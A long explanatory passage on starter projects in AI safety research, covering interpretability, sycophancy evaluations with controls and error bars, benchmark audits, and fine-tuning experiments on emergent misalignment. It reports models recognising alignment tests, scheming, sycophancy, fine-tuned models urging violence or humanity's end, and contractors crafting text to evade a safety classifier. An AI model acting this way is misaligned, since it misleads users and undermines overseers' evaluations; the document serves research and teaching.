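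Some people think the change goes too far. An online critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals and then have to compete with methods that skip it. The work that survives is whatever scores well on the task, which may not improve anyone's understanding. One reader of the team's announcement doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Google DeepMind partly agrees, and wants some of the field to keep doing undirected research.

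This dispute is about how a whole field should spend its time, and the critics may well be right that the field needs both kinds of work. But a beginner with a free weekend especially needs a way to find out that they are wrong, and a proxy task provides one. The task can be as simple as predicting what a change to the model will do and then checking.

### Did interpretability attract too many newcomers?

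When 80,000 Hours interviewed Nanda in 2025, the interviewer said interpretability had grown in four years from a small effort to a field of hundreds of people. Nanda had mentored about 50 of them. Some people in alignment think this growth drew effort away from more important work.

*A rocket interpretability analogy* compares the field to the American space programme, whose budget benefited from an overlap with military technology. On this view, interpretability grew partly because it could also help companies build more capable AI. Several people replied with the simpler explanation that interpretability offers well-defined projects with quick feedback and seems less strange to academics than most alignment research. One of them doubted that interpretability research had yet made any major difference to AI capabilities.

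That reply explains the growth but doesn't show that it was good. Its author also thought more people should work on the vague, discouraging problems, and compared the field to someone looking for lost keys under a streetlight. The features that make interpretability a good first project may also keep too many people working on it afterwards.

Another commenter thought many young researchers chose interpretability because it also prepared them for well-paid jobs in ordinary machine learning. Someone else asked whether people who already liked machine learning were instead drawn to the part of alignment most similar to it. Nobody in the discussion had data to decide between the two explanations.

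Easy entry may also have lowered the quality of the work. *The Field at a Glance* (2026), one newcomer's notes on interpretability, describes the field as accessible and full of opportunities, but also full of wrong conclusions and impressive-looking tests that can waste hundreds of hours. This is one person's impression and draws heavily on Nanda's writing, but it fits his advice to assume that a result, especially an exciting one, is false until proven otherwise.

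Google DeepMind is unsure whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. Nanda, who admits to being "incredibly biased" in favour of interpretability, still encourages people who care mainly about safety to consider other areas before they commit. He thinks scalable oversight and AI control are neglected by comparison. AI control tries to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its operators.

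## Evaluations run through an API as a first project, from 2023

People who took Nanda's advice to look beyond interpretability could run an evaluation through an API, which needed even less equipment. It required no graphics processor and no model training. If the service returns ten short answers a second, 8,000 answers take less than 15 minutes. In 2022, Shlegeris had proposed studying models from their outputs, and an evaluation adds a score that other people can check.

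Marius Hobbhahn wrote in Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024) that evaluation required less background knowledge than many other fields. This made it "much easier to get started", and newcomers could contribute usefully very early. Many simple questions about models still had no answer, so most progress came from running straightforward experiments quickly. Hobbhahn had shared the guide with hackathon participants in November 2023.

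Hobbhahn's advice was "Just measure something and iterate". The newcomer picks a behaviour, tries to produce it with prompts, turns the best attempts into a formal test, and looks for weaknesses in the test. He strongly recommended this over a general course of study, even for people fairly new to language models. Apollo Research's business is testing models and it wanted more people in the field, so its enthusiasm calls for some caution, though anyone can check how little equipment the work needs.

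Hobbhahn later started a shared document, *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, which grew to more than 100 suggestions. Some would suit a doctoral student, but others should take a newcomer a few days or weeks. Here are three of the easier ones.

| Task | Estimated time | What the newcomer does |
|---|---|---|
| Improve an existing evaluation | 2 days to 1 month | Reads its questions closely, writes a quality scale from 1 to 10, has a language model apply it, and checks a sample of the ratings |
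| Compare stated and revealed preferences | 2–10 days | Turns questions about, say, seeking power into small scenarios in which the model can act, and checks whether its answers predict its actions |
| Add error bars | 2–8 weeks | Calculates the statistical uncertainty of scores on at least five evaluations |

### One evaluation, step by step

A newcomer could build a full project from the earlier example of a model that goes along with a user's wrong answer, which researchers call sycophancy. BlueDot Impact included several experiments on sycophancy in an early list of ideas for its course participants. The list also encouraged people to build evaluations around whatever they knew unusually well, such as banking rules or a language other than English. That is good advice here because someone who knows the subject can write new questions and spot a bad answer.

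The first step is to define the behavior so that a model can pass or fail. For example, a model gives way if it adopts the user's wrong answer to a question it can otherwise answer correctly. "The model is too agreeable" is too vague because it fits almost any conversation. The newcomer should also write down beforehand what would count against the hypothesis, such as the model giving way no more often than in a control.

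The controls are versions of the same question that differ in one respect. If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the four versions might be these.

| Version | What the prompt adds | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | Whether the model knows the answer |
| Mention | "Sydney was one of the options in a quiz." | Whether seeing the wrong answer is enough to mislead it |
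| Wrong belief | "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney." | Whether the user's opinion has a further effect |
| Right belief | "I'm fairly sure it's Canberra." | Whether the model simply contradicts people |

Without controls, an evaluation that keeps the questions the model answered correctly once and counts every later mistake as giving way will overstate the effect of pressure from the user. If the model gets those questions right 90% of the time, it will miss about one in ten of them on a second attempt without any pressure.

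Next, the newcomer words each version several ways, since "It's Sydney, right?" may have a different effect from "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney". The prompts used to explore the model should stay out of the final test. Apollo Research advises benchmark designers to interact with the model as little as possible, because they may otherwise tailor the test to one model's quirks.

The newcomer then collects several answers to each prompt, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for evaluations, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this randomness typically causes more uncertainty than the choice of questions, so averaging several answers can make a test much more sensitive.

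The simplest way to score the answers is with a fixed rule. The prompt can ask the model to put its final answer on the last line, and a program can compare that line with the right answer. A cruder program that searches the whole reply for "Sydney" would wrongly mark "Canberra, not Sydney" as conceding to the wrong answer. A judge model is more flexible for free-form replies, but the newcomer has to find out how often it is wrong.

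To do so, they might label 100 replies by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts or which version produced each reply. If p is the true rate of giving way, s is the share of real cases that the judge catches, and f is the share of other replies that it wrongly flags, the judge will report a rate of

s · p + f · (1 − p)

With s at 90% and f at 5%, a true rate of 20% comes out as 22%, which is close enough for many purposes. A true rate of 2% comes out as 6.7%, and most of the flagged replies are false alarms. The newcomer can correct for this by subtracting f from the reported rate and dividing by s − f, provided that the judge makes the same mistakes in every version. It may not, because it may misread a polite reply such as "I can see why you'd think of Sydney, but it's Canberra", which will mostly appear when the user has stated a wrong belief. The hand labels should therefore include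 replies from all four versions.

Testing the whole procedure on a comparison with a known result is also useful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model and should show no difference. To check that the procedure can detect a real difference, the newcomer can instruct the model to agree with whatever the user believes. If the measured rate of giving way hardly changes, the test probably can't detect it.

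Finally, the newcomer reads the transcripts. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, report reviewing 6,390 transcripts from safety evaluations and finding quality problems that included refusals and faulty tools. A program that checks only for the wrong answer will count a refusal as the model sticking to its original answer. Reading even 50 transcripts should reveal this if it happens often.

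### What Inspect does, and what it leaves to the user

In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute released *Inspect*, a free framework that handles most of the routine programming. Apollo Research then added it to the starter guide as the main tool to learn. An Inspect evaluation has a dataset of prompts and target answers, a solver that gets an answer from the model, and a scorer that grades that answer. A short factual test takes about 15 lines of code.

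Inspect runs many prompts in parallel, can store answers to avoid paying for them twice, and logs every exchange, which the user can read in a viewer. It calculates the average score and its standard error. It supports more than 20 companies' services as well as downloaded models, so the user can usually run the same test on another model by changing one setting. For agents that execute code, it provides a sandbox, an isolated computer where they can do less damage. A companion collection has over 200 ready-made evaluations.

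The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has built its evaluation platform on Inspect. The institute is promoting its own product here, but the adoption matters to a newcomer who wants a job, because they can practise with an employer's tools, much as Ziegler did when he reimplemented PPO in 2018.

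In the tutorial's judge-model example, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user names another grader. In the sycophancy project, the model would then be judging whether it had given in to the user. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* page explains how to assign a separate grader. Inspect also can't determine whether the mention version is a fair control, or whether anyone has checked the target answers.

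### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose the model gives the user's wrong answer on 30% of 100 prompts in the wrong-belief version, and the same kind of wrong answer on 20% of 100 prompts in the mention version. Each version uses different questions, with one answer to each. The standard error of the difference, which shows how far it would typically vary by chance from one such test to another, is

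√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.061

or 6.1 percentage points. By the usual convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Ten points is only 1.64 standard errors, so this result doesn't establish a difference. With 400 prompts in each version, the standard error halves to 3.0 points and the same ten-point gap is easily significant.

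| Prompts per version | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference | Chance of detecting a true gap of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.1 points | −2 to 22 points | 38% |
| 400 | 3.0 points | 4 to 16 points | 91% |

The last column is the one to look at before running anything. If the true rates are 30% and 20%, a newcomer with 100 prompts per version will usually miss the effect and may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't give way. About 290 prompts per version would give an 80% chance of finding it.

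Using the same questions in both versions makes the test more sensitive without more API calls. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller recommends this for comparing two models, and it works equally well for two versions of a prompt. Say that the model is wrong in both versions on 15 of 100 questions, only in the wrong-belief version on another 15, and only in the mention version on 5. The rates are still 30% and 20%, but the standard error is now

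√(15 + 5 − (15 − 5)² / 100) / 100 = 0.044

The difference is 2.3 standard errors from zero, so 100 questions are enough in this case. Pairing helps because some questions are hard in either version, and comparing the two versions of each question removes that source of variation.

Repeated answers can make a result look more certain than it is. Five answers to each of 100 questions make 500 answers, but if the model nearly always repeats itself, the extra 400 add very little information. The easy solution is to average the five answers to each question and calculate the standard error from those 100 averages. According to *evalci*, which cites Miller's work, a standard error that allows for repeated answers can be more than three times the usual one.

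Several wordings of one question cause the same problem, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* treats them as a group. It also reports Messing's 2026 finding that typical evaluation software produces standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error were twice the 3.0 points in the table, the result from 400 prompts would no longer be significant.

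A newcomer who tests 20 unrelated behaviours should also expect about one significant result by chance, which is another reason to write the hypothesis down first.

### When the test itself is wrong

More prompts reduce random error but don't fix a bad question. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, is a good example because its creators took so much care. Three expert engineers checked every candidate problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. Each problem comes from a real change to public software, and a model passes if its code satisfies hidden tests.

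In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description didn't specify, such as a particular function name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

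The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, where faulty tests are more likely. But even if all the other problems were perfect, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. The best published score had risen by only six points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so this many flaws could easily hide real progress.

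OpenAI also found leaks. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced the original solution or specific wording for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID number. OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. Because leaks raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, the total doesn't show how good a model is.

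OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but audited that too a few months later. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The audit also gives some idea of how well automated checking works. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken, while a separate group of engineers marked 34.1%. The two groups' descriptions of what was wrong overlapped in 74% of the cases the agents categorised.

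A newcomer can avoid leaks at first by writing new questions. Publishing them all could put them in the next model's training data, so it is safer to publish the method with a few examples and share the rest privately. Faulty scoring is harder to avoid. Wei argues in *Successful language model evals* that the grading needs to be "extremely correct", which for a beginner probably means writing fewer questions and spending more time checking them.

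Models that recognise when they are being tested are harder to deal with. This is a later form of the absent supervisor problem in the 2017 gridworlds. Apollo Research reported in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified alignment evaluations as tests. In his list, Hobbhahn suggests a way to measure this through an API. The newcomer tells the model to answer in one language if a prompt seems to be part of a test and in another if it doesn't, then compares its replies to test prompts with its replies in real conversations.

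Measuring a model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't remove that awareness, and someone with only API access can't suppress it by steering the model's activations. In October 2026, Apollo Research argued that evaluators looking for scheming, in which a model conceals its real aims, need deep and lasting access inside AI companies. An outsider can still show that a model misbehaves, but good behavior during a test is much weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

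Hosted models also change. The examples on the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect page once used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and now use GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If a company withdraws a model or updates it under the same name, nobody can repeat the original test. Recording the exact version and date helps, as does saving every answer. Including one open-weight model helps more, because other people can rerun that part of the test on the same weights.

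### A score that soon goes out of date

A beginner may spend a month measuring a model that hardly anybody will use a year later, without learning why it behaves as it does. Apollo Research accepts part of this objection, writing in its guide that behavioural tests cover only a small part of what a user might type, and that good interpretability tools would give more precise information about a model's mechanisms. Testing a model before and after fine-tuning can narrow down the cause of a behaviour, but many hosted models can't be retrained by outsiders.

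The argument for the project is that it teaches experimental design, which remains useful after the model is outdated. To finish the sycophancy test properly, the newcomer has to define a behaviour, rule out other explanations, measure the judge's errors and decide how much data is enough. They could use the same skills to study steering vectors or an RL agent. Apollo Research similarly advises that people learn to do science by doing it, with an experienced supervisor where possible. I know of no comparison of how much people learn from this project and from other starter projects.

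The reply works only if the newcomer designs something. Running one of Inspect's ready-made evaluations on the latest model takes a single command, and the score may be out of date within weeks. Comparing the mention and wrong-belief versions stays useful longer, since other people can repeat the comparison on each new model and see whether the gap has closed.

### Which evaluations are still worth a newcomer's time?

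Improving an existing evaluation looks like a better project now, after OpenAI's two audits, than when Hobbhahn suggested it. If about 30% of a leading benchmark's tasks can be broken, less famous benchmarks probably contain many errors too. OpenAI notes that AI agents have made such flaws much easier to find, so one person can do the work. OpenAI also wants experienced software developers to build the next coding benchmarks, so a newcomer without that background would do better to audit a subject they know.

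Reliability is another good topic. Hobbhahn points out in the list that most evaluations measure what a model can do, and few measure how consistently it does it. If a model succeeds on 80% of attempts at a task, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. The second figure matters more to a company that wants to use the model for customer service. Hobbhahn allows two weeks for a first version.

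The list also included converting published evaluations to Inspect. More than 200 are already available, so it helps to check what is left before starting. The work is still useful practice in working on shared code. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), about maintaining the Inspect collection, concludes that such work requires statistical rigour and community coordination beyond what ordinary software development needs.

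A day or two of reading is worthwhile before starting a project on any topic. Apollo Research writes in *An opinionated evals reading list* that people can get a long way by tinkering, but that other researchers' papers have saved its team many months of work.

Hobbhahn suggests a harder project for people who want a job in evaluation. They pick a dangerous capability named in an AI company's safety framework, describe how it could lead to harm, and build a test for it, since the frameworks don't specify exactly how to test for these capabilities. He thinks this may be the fastest way to demonstrate competence, and estimates that a rough version takes a week and a good one up to several months.

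## Fine-tuning experiments on open-weight models, 2025 and 2026

An evaluation measures a model as its developer left it, so a newcomer who finds an unwanted behavior can usually only guess which part of training caused it. With an open-weight model, they can test a possible cause directly, and by 2025 this took only two short training runs. They fine-tune one copy on a suspect dataset and another on a harmless version of the same data, then ask both copies the same questions.

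### Why retraining became affordable

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, which takes far more memory than running the model. As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, the training software also has to store two running averages for each parameter it adjusts. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each of the model's large tables of parameters, W, unchanged and trains a correction to it:

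W + BA

B and A are thin matrices, and their shared narrow dimension is the rank. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank is 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096.

Parameters in W: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216

Parameters that LoRA trains: 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072

That is one parameter in 128. But BA can't represent every possible correction. At rank 1, every row of BA is a multiple of A. For example, if B is the column (2, 1) and A is the row (3, 0, 1), the rows of BA are (6, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 1). Hu and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning mostly needs simple corrections like this. In their tests on four kinds of model, including GPT-3, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

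LoRA cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. That is still far too much for a newcomer, because the unchanged parameters also have to fit in memory, so capable small models were as important as LoRA. A model with four billion parameters takes about eight gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, and about two at four bits. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026) describes a class project at Georgia Tech that fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model of this size, at four-bit precision.

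### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The class project followed up a finding from February 2025, when Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for programming help with insecure code and doesn't mention the security holes. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes recommended violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas.

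The control datasets make the result more convincing. One contained secure code, and in another the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate educational purpose. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original paper as finding that matched controls did not produce the effect. Training on code therefore can't explain it, nor can training on insecure code written on request.

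GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues had picked those eight because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen before the test, GPT-4o's rate was 6%. Qwen-Coder, an open-weight model, gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini showed signs of misalignment only when questions asked it to fill in a template. A newcomer can still use the eight questions to compare a model with its control, but shouldn't treat the resulting rate as typical of the model.

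### A list of follow-up questions, with a price

Within days, Betley and Daniel Tan published *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list of questions they hoped other people would take up. The easier ones involve changing one part of the original experiment, such as making half the code secure, replacing the security holes with ordinary bugs, or retraining all the parameters instead of using LoRA. Others are about whether the same kind of generalisation occurs without misalignment, for example whether a model trained to predict harsh penances for sins becomes religious in other conversations.

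Newcomers had the code, the data and a contrast that was easy to understand, but they had to pay for training. One run on GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service cost about $32. The list recommends training at least a couple of models per setup, because the strength of the effect varies with the random seed. Training on insecure and secure code with three seeds each would take six runs and cost about $192, not counting the cost of generating answers or using a judge model. OpenAI also tried to reject training data that would make a model misaligned, and Betley and colleagues had to remove their most suspicious examples. An open-weight model avoids the fee and the rejections but requires a graphics processor, which one commenter had borrowed for a few weeks.

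Tennant, Timm and colleagues (2025) did the replication in *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* during the final project week of ARENA, a training programme whose tutorials Nanda recommends. They reproduced the effect in an OpenAI model and found a stronger effect in a smaller Llama model, especially after training on dangerous medical advice. Fine-tuning the misaligned models on optimistic opinions about the future of AI returned them to their original level of alignment. A week is a realistic length for a starter project, although they had several people and ARENA's resources.

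The list also drew in experienced researchers. Shallow Review's *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* counts 17 papers on emergent misalignment in its 2025 survey and credits the list with starting a new agenda. By September 2025, all four recent papers on Evans's website dealt with traits that models pick up in training or with ways to control them. In one, a model passed traits to another through data consisting only of numbers. Evans lists Betley and Tan among the people he has mentored, so the original finding came partly from early-career researchers with an experienced supervisor.

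Betley and Tan warned that variation between seeds, answers and wordings made these problems "significantly more difficult" than they might seem. The comments on their list support this. One person fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, asked each question five times and saw no misaligned answers. If 5% of answers were misaligned, five answers to a question would still all be fine 77% of the time. Another person got one alarming answer from Llama 3.3 70B, about surveillance and starting wars, then asked the same question 1,000 more times without getting anything as bad.

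### Getting the effect in a three-billion-parameter model

Fine-tuning on insecure code often has little effect on small models. One commenter found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers a third as often as a 32-billion-parameter one, and suspected that the smaller model was worse at recognising insecure code. Fine-tuning on harmful advice has a much stronger effect. Edward Turner and colleagues (not the group that steered GPT-2) released datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions for extreme sports.

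Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used all three to train separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B with rank-32 LoRA. Each run used roughly 5,400 to 6,400 examples, in 337 to 397 updates of 16 examples each. They then asked every copy 168 questions outside its training subject, repeating each question eight times.

| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
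| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% on eight selected questions, 6% on 48 others |
| Qwen-Coder | Insecure code | About 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Bad medical advice | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Risky financial advice | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dangerous sports advice | 27.3% |

The table shows that a newcomer can use a model that fits on an ordinary graphics card and still get a rate high enough to study. The questions and judges differ, so the table isn't evidence that the small model is worse than GPT-4o.

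Haseeb and Tahir could also look for the cause inside the model. They replaced the outputs of five attention heads, which move information between words, with those of the original model. This cut the finance copy's misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%, while replacing random heads made little difference. The test used only nine prompts. These came from a set they had built around misaligned answers by the medical copy, which probably explains why the starting rate was higher than 34.5%.

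Bad medical advice is a less surprising cause of misalignment than insecure code, because a model trained to give reckless advice to patients needs to generalise only a little to give reckless advice about something else. Schreiber and Goldstein found significant misalignment in all 12 open models they trained on medical advice, but in only 28% of their combinations of model and seed for insecure code. A beginner who wants a working experiment should probably start with the medical data. Insecure code is a better test of how far a narrow habit can spread, but it is much more likely to produce no significant misalignment.

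### Do results from small models hold for large ones?

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned two copies each of GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, one copy on secure code and the other on insecure code. They gave each copy 240 unfinished sentences to complete, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. For that sentence, the secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure copy wrote about threatening the other person with a gun. They subtracted the secure copy's result from the insecure copy's because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment a little.

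Only two of the 12 open models showed the effect with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more showed it with one seed. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference on a ten-point scale was 0.99 (not significant) with one seed and 2.06 (significant) with the other. A newcomer who trained that model once could have reported either result. Across all 13 models, size and severity had a correlation of 0.67, mostly because of the largest models.

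Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They trained eight open models, with four to 70 billion parameters, on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, they report

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

which is the share of the possible worsening that took place. A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, since the rate could have risen by 40 points and rose by 20. The average was 0.236 for Qwen3-8B and 0.197 for the larger Qwen3-32B, while the 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3 were practically level. The highest value, 0.565, belonged to a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model.

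The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Domingues and colleagues tested nothing above 70 billion parameters, so they couldn't have seen a threshold at 200 billion. Their average rate across models for insecure code on the original eight questions was also 0.00, much as Schreiber and Goldstein would predict. The disagreement over harmful advice is harder to reconcile. Schreiber and Goldstein found an even stronger correlation with model size for medical data (0.90), while the averages from Domingues and colleagues show nothing similar. Differences in models, questions and training settings could all be responsible.

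The safest course for a starter project is to claim only what the experiment tested. Repeating the experiment on two model sizes from the same family takes little compute and at least shows whether the result changes between them. But finding no effect at four billion parameters is very weak evidence about a model 100 times larger.

LoRA may also affect the results. Domingues and colleagues found almost no change in Qwen3.8-27B, with an average of 0.001. In 48 of the model's 64 layers, an unusual mechanism moves information between words, and their LoRA setup did not modify it. The model may be resistant to emergent misalignment, or the training may not have reached the parts that matter.

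### Results that come from the data or from damage

Rao and colleagues nearly published a result that was largely an artifact of answer length, a mistake a beginner could easily make. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned, recovered after only 40 safe examples, and stayed aligned through the second round of risky training. This seemed to show that a tiny amount of good data both reverses misalignment and protects against it, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the third phase, and most of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared.

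A control dataset should match the harmful one in everything except the harm. Comparing the two datasets' average length, format and vocabulary takes minutes and doesn't require a GPU.

Hao and Andrews also read the answers that their judge model had marked as misaligned, and found that some did not show emergent misalignment. They distinguish three cases. A model trained on risky financial advice may give more of it when asked about money, as it was trained to do. It may bring up finance when answering an open question, such as what it would wish for. Or it may become hostile or reckless on any subject. They count only the third case as emergent. One of their models, trained on fiction, answered a question about scuba safety with a rambling story. Another, trained on customer support, told a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. The judge marked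 that answer as misaligned, but Hao and Andrews attributed it to the model's ignorance of how outlets work.

They told the judge what the training data contained and asked it to count only the third case, which lowered the rates. Betley replied that a few wrongly counted answers matter less when testing only whether the effect exists. They matter a lot when comparing models, because one model may return to its training subject more often than another.

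Fine-tuning can also make a model less competent, and a less competent model gives more bad answers. Domingues and colleagues test for this with science questions, school mathematics and instructions that a program can check. They flag any model that loses more than five percentage points on these tests while becoming more misaligned. The Ministral model with the worst misalignment score had lost 6.7 points, so part of its apparent misalignment may be due to lost ability.

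Incoherent answers also distort the figures, because the usual scoring discards them. If a damaged model gives 100 answers and 30 are gibberish and 14 are harmful, the reported rate is 14 out of 70, or 20%, though only 14% of all the answers were harmful. In the same benchmark, the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by 26.5 percentage points on average. A newcomer should report the coherent share next to the misalignment rate and run a short ability test before and after training.

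Stopping training earlier may avoid some of the misalignment, and testing this makes a good small project because the training software can save copies of the model during training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy every few updates. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by update 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. Across the seven runs in which insecure code caused misalignment, stopping before it appeared preserved 93% of task performance on average. Early stopping worked much less well with medical advice, where misalignment appeared while the model was still learning the task.

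### What the project lists of 2025 and 2026 ask for

Few lists gave newcomers as much to start from as Betley and Tan's. Anthropic's 2025 *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* is for AI researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks but don't know what work would help. Members of Anthropic's alignment team each described problems they thought important, including many they had no capacity to work on themselves. The list is useful evidence of what a large employer wants, but open problems are much bigger than starter projects, so a newcomer would have to find a piece small enough to finish.

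The first unit of BlueDot Impact's project course is about picking a project. Its *Project ideas* section allots ten minutes to three sources: BlueDot's guide for software engineers, a review of the field, and a collection called "30-hour Open Weight Safety Projects". The optional reading includes the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, a paper on the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and a list of projects on making open-weight models resistant to harmful retraining.

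| List | Intended reader | What it provides | What a newcomer has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Open problems in emergent misalignment* | Anyone planning a follow-up | Specific questions, code, data and a price per run | Several seeds and careful controls |
| Anthropic's recommendations | AI researchers looking for a useful direction | Problems that a developer's own team considers important | A small first experiment |
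| BlueDot Impact's project course | Course participants choosing a project | Short reading, including projects planned for 30 hours | A choice of question |

Researchers have since answered some of the questions from March 2025. They have found many more datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and have produced it with rank-1 LoRA. Newer papers leave open questions that would take a similar amount of work. Domingues and colleagues trained each of their 104 combinations of model and dataset only once, and only one person checked their judge models' scores. Someone with a single graphics processor could train one small model from that benchmark on one of its datasets, using five different seeds, to measure how much the published result varies between runs.

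## What followers of the older suggestions would have missed and kept

Someone who had followed the advice of 2018 or 2019 would find it awkward to train one small model with five different seeds. They would know better than most people why a single run isn't enough, but they might never have loaded a language model.

Two hypothetical newcomers, one starting in 2019 and the other in 2025, have 200 hours each. Their timetables are invented, but the tasks come from the guides of the time. The 2019 newcomer spends 50 hours reading papers, 110 hours getting DQN and PPO to work, and 40 hours on the side-effects gridworld. The 2025 newcomer spends 70 hours writing a small transformer and learning the main interpretability techniques, 50 hours on throwaway projects such as the happiness vector, 50 hours on a sycophancy evaluation, and 30 hours fine-tuning a small model.

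| | 2019 newcomer | 2025 newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Training a network from nothing, finding silent bugs, comparing seeds | Reading and changing activations, writing prompts, sampling answers, checking a judge model, fine-tuning |
| A question they can answer | Does this penalty stop the agent pushing the box into the corner? | Does a user's stated belief change the model's answer? |
| Evidence for an employer | A PPO implementation that matches published scores | A write-up with code, controls and error bars, about a model people use |
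| Main gap | Has never worked with a language model | Has never had to find out why a network isn't learning |

The table makes the 2025 newcomer look better prepared, partly because it lists methods but not how well anyone learned them. Thirty hours of fine-tuning is enough for the 2025 newcomer to get a result, but perhaps not enough to notice a flaw such as control answers that are twice as long as the harmful ones. The 2019 newcomer has spent 110 hours on two algorithms and probably knows them thoroughly.

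### Methods the older projects didn't teach

The 2019 newcomer has no practice with transformer internals, prompting, repeated sampling, fine-tuning or judge models. Some of these gaps close quickly, since anyone who has debugged PPO can learn to call an API in an afternoon. Judge models are a bigger adjustment because they can be wrong, unlike the score in an Atari game. After 110 hours of relying on that score, it takes some discipline to label 100 replies by hand to measure the judge's error rate.

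Transformer internals probably take the longest to learn. Mukobi allowed at least 100 hours for them in 2022, and Nanda now allows about 200 for all the basics of interpretability. Someone who can already build and train a network should need less time.

The habits from deep RL carry over to language-model work. Achiam's rule of repeating every run with several seeds would have helped anyone who trained Llama 3.1 70B on insecure code, because the result depended on the seed. Trying new code on an easy task first, keeping a log, and suspecting a bug before adjusting the settings are also useful with language models.

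Daniel Ziegler's career is the usual example. After his six weeks of deep RL, he joined OpenAI's safety team, where he turned researchers' ideas into prototypes. About four months after joining, he told Wiblin and Harris about the team's work on natural language. He then led the paper on fine-tuning GPT-2 on human preferences with PPO, one of the algorithms he had practised on games.

By 2022, Daniel Ziegler was leading the adversarial training team at Redwood Research. He described the team's first project in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one, which was not supposed to describe anyone being injured. A separate classifier checked each sentence, and the software kept sampling until the classifier accepted one. Contractors used the classifier's score to help them write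 injuries it would miss, and GPT-3 paraphrased their successful attempts to produce more. The team then trained the classifier on these examples.

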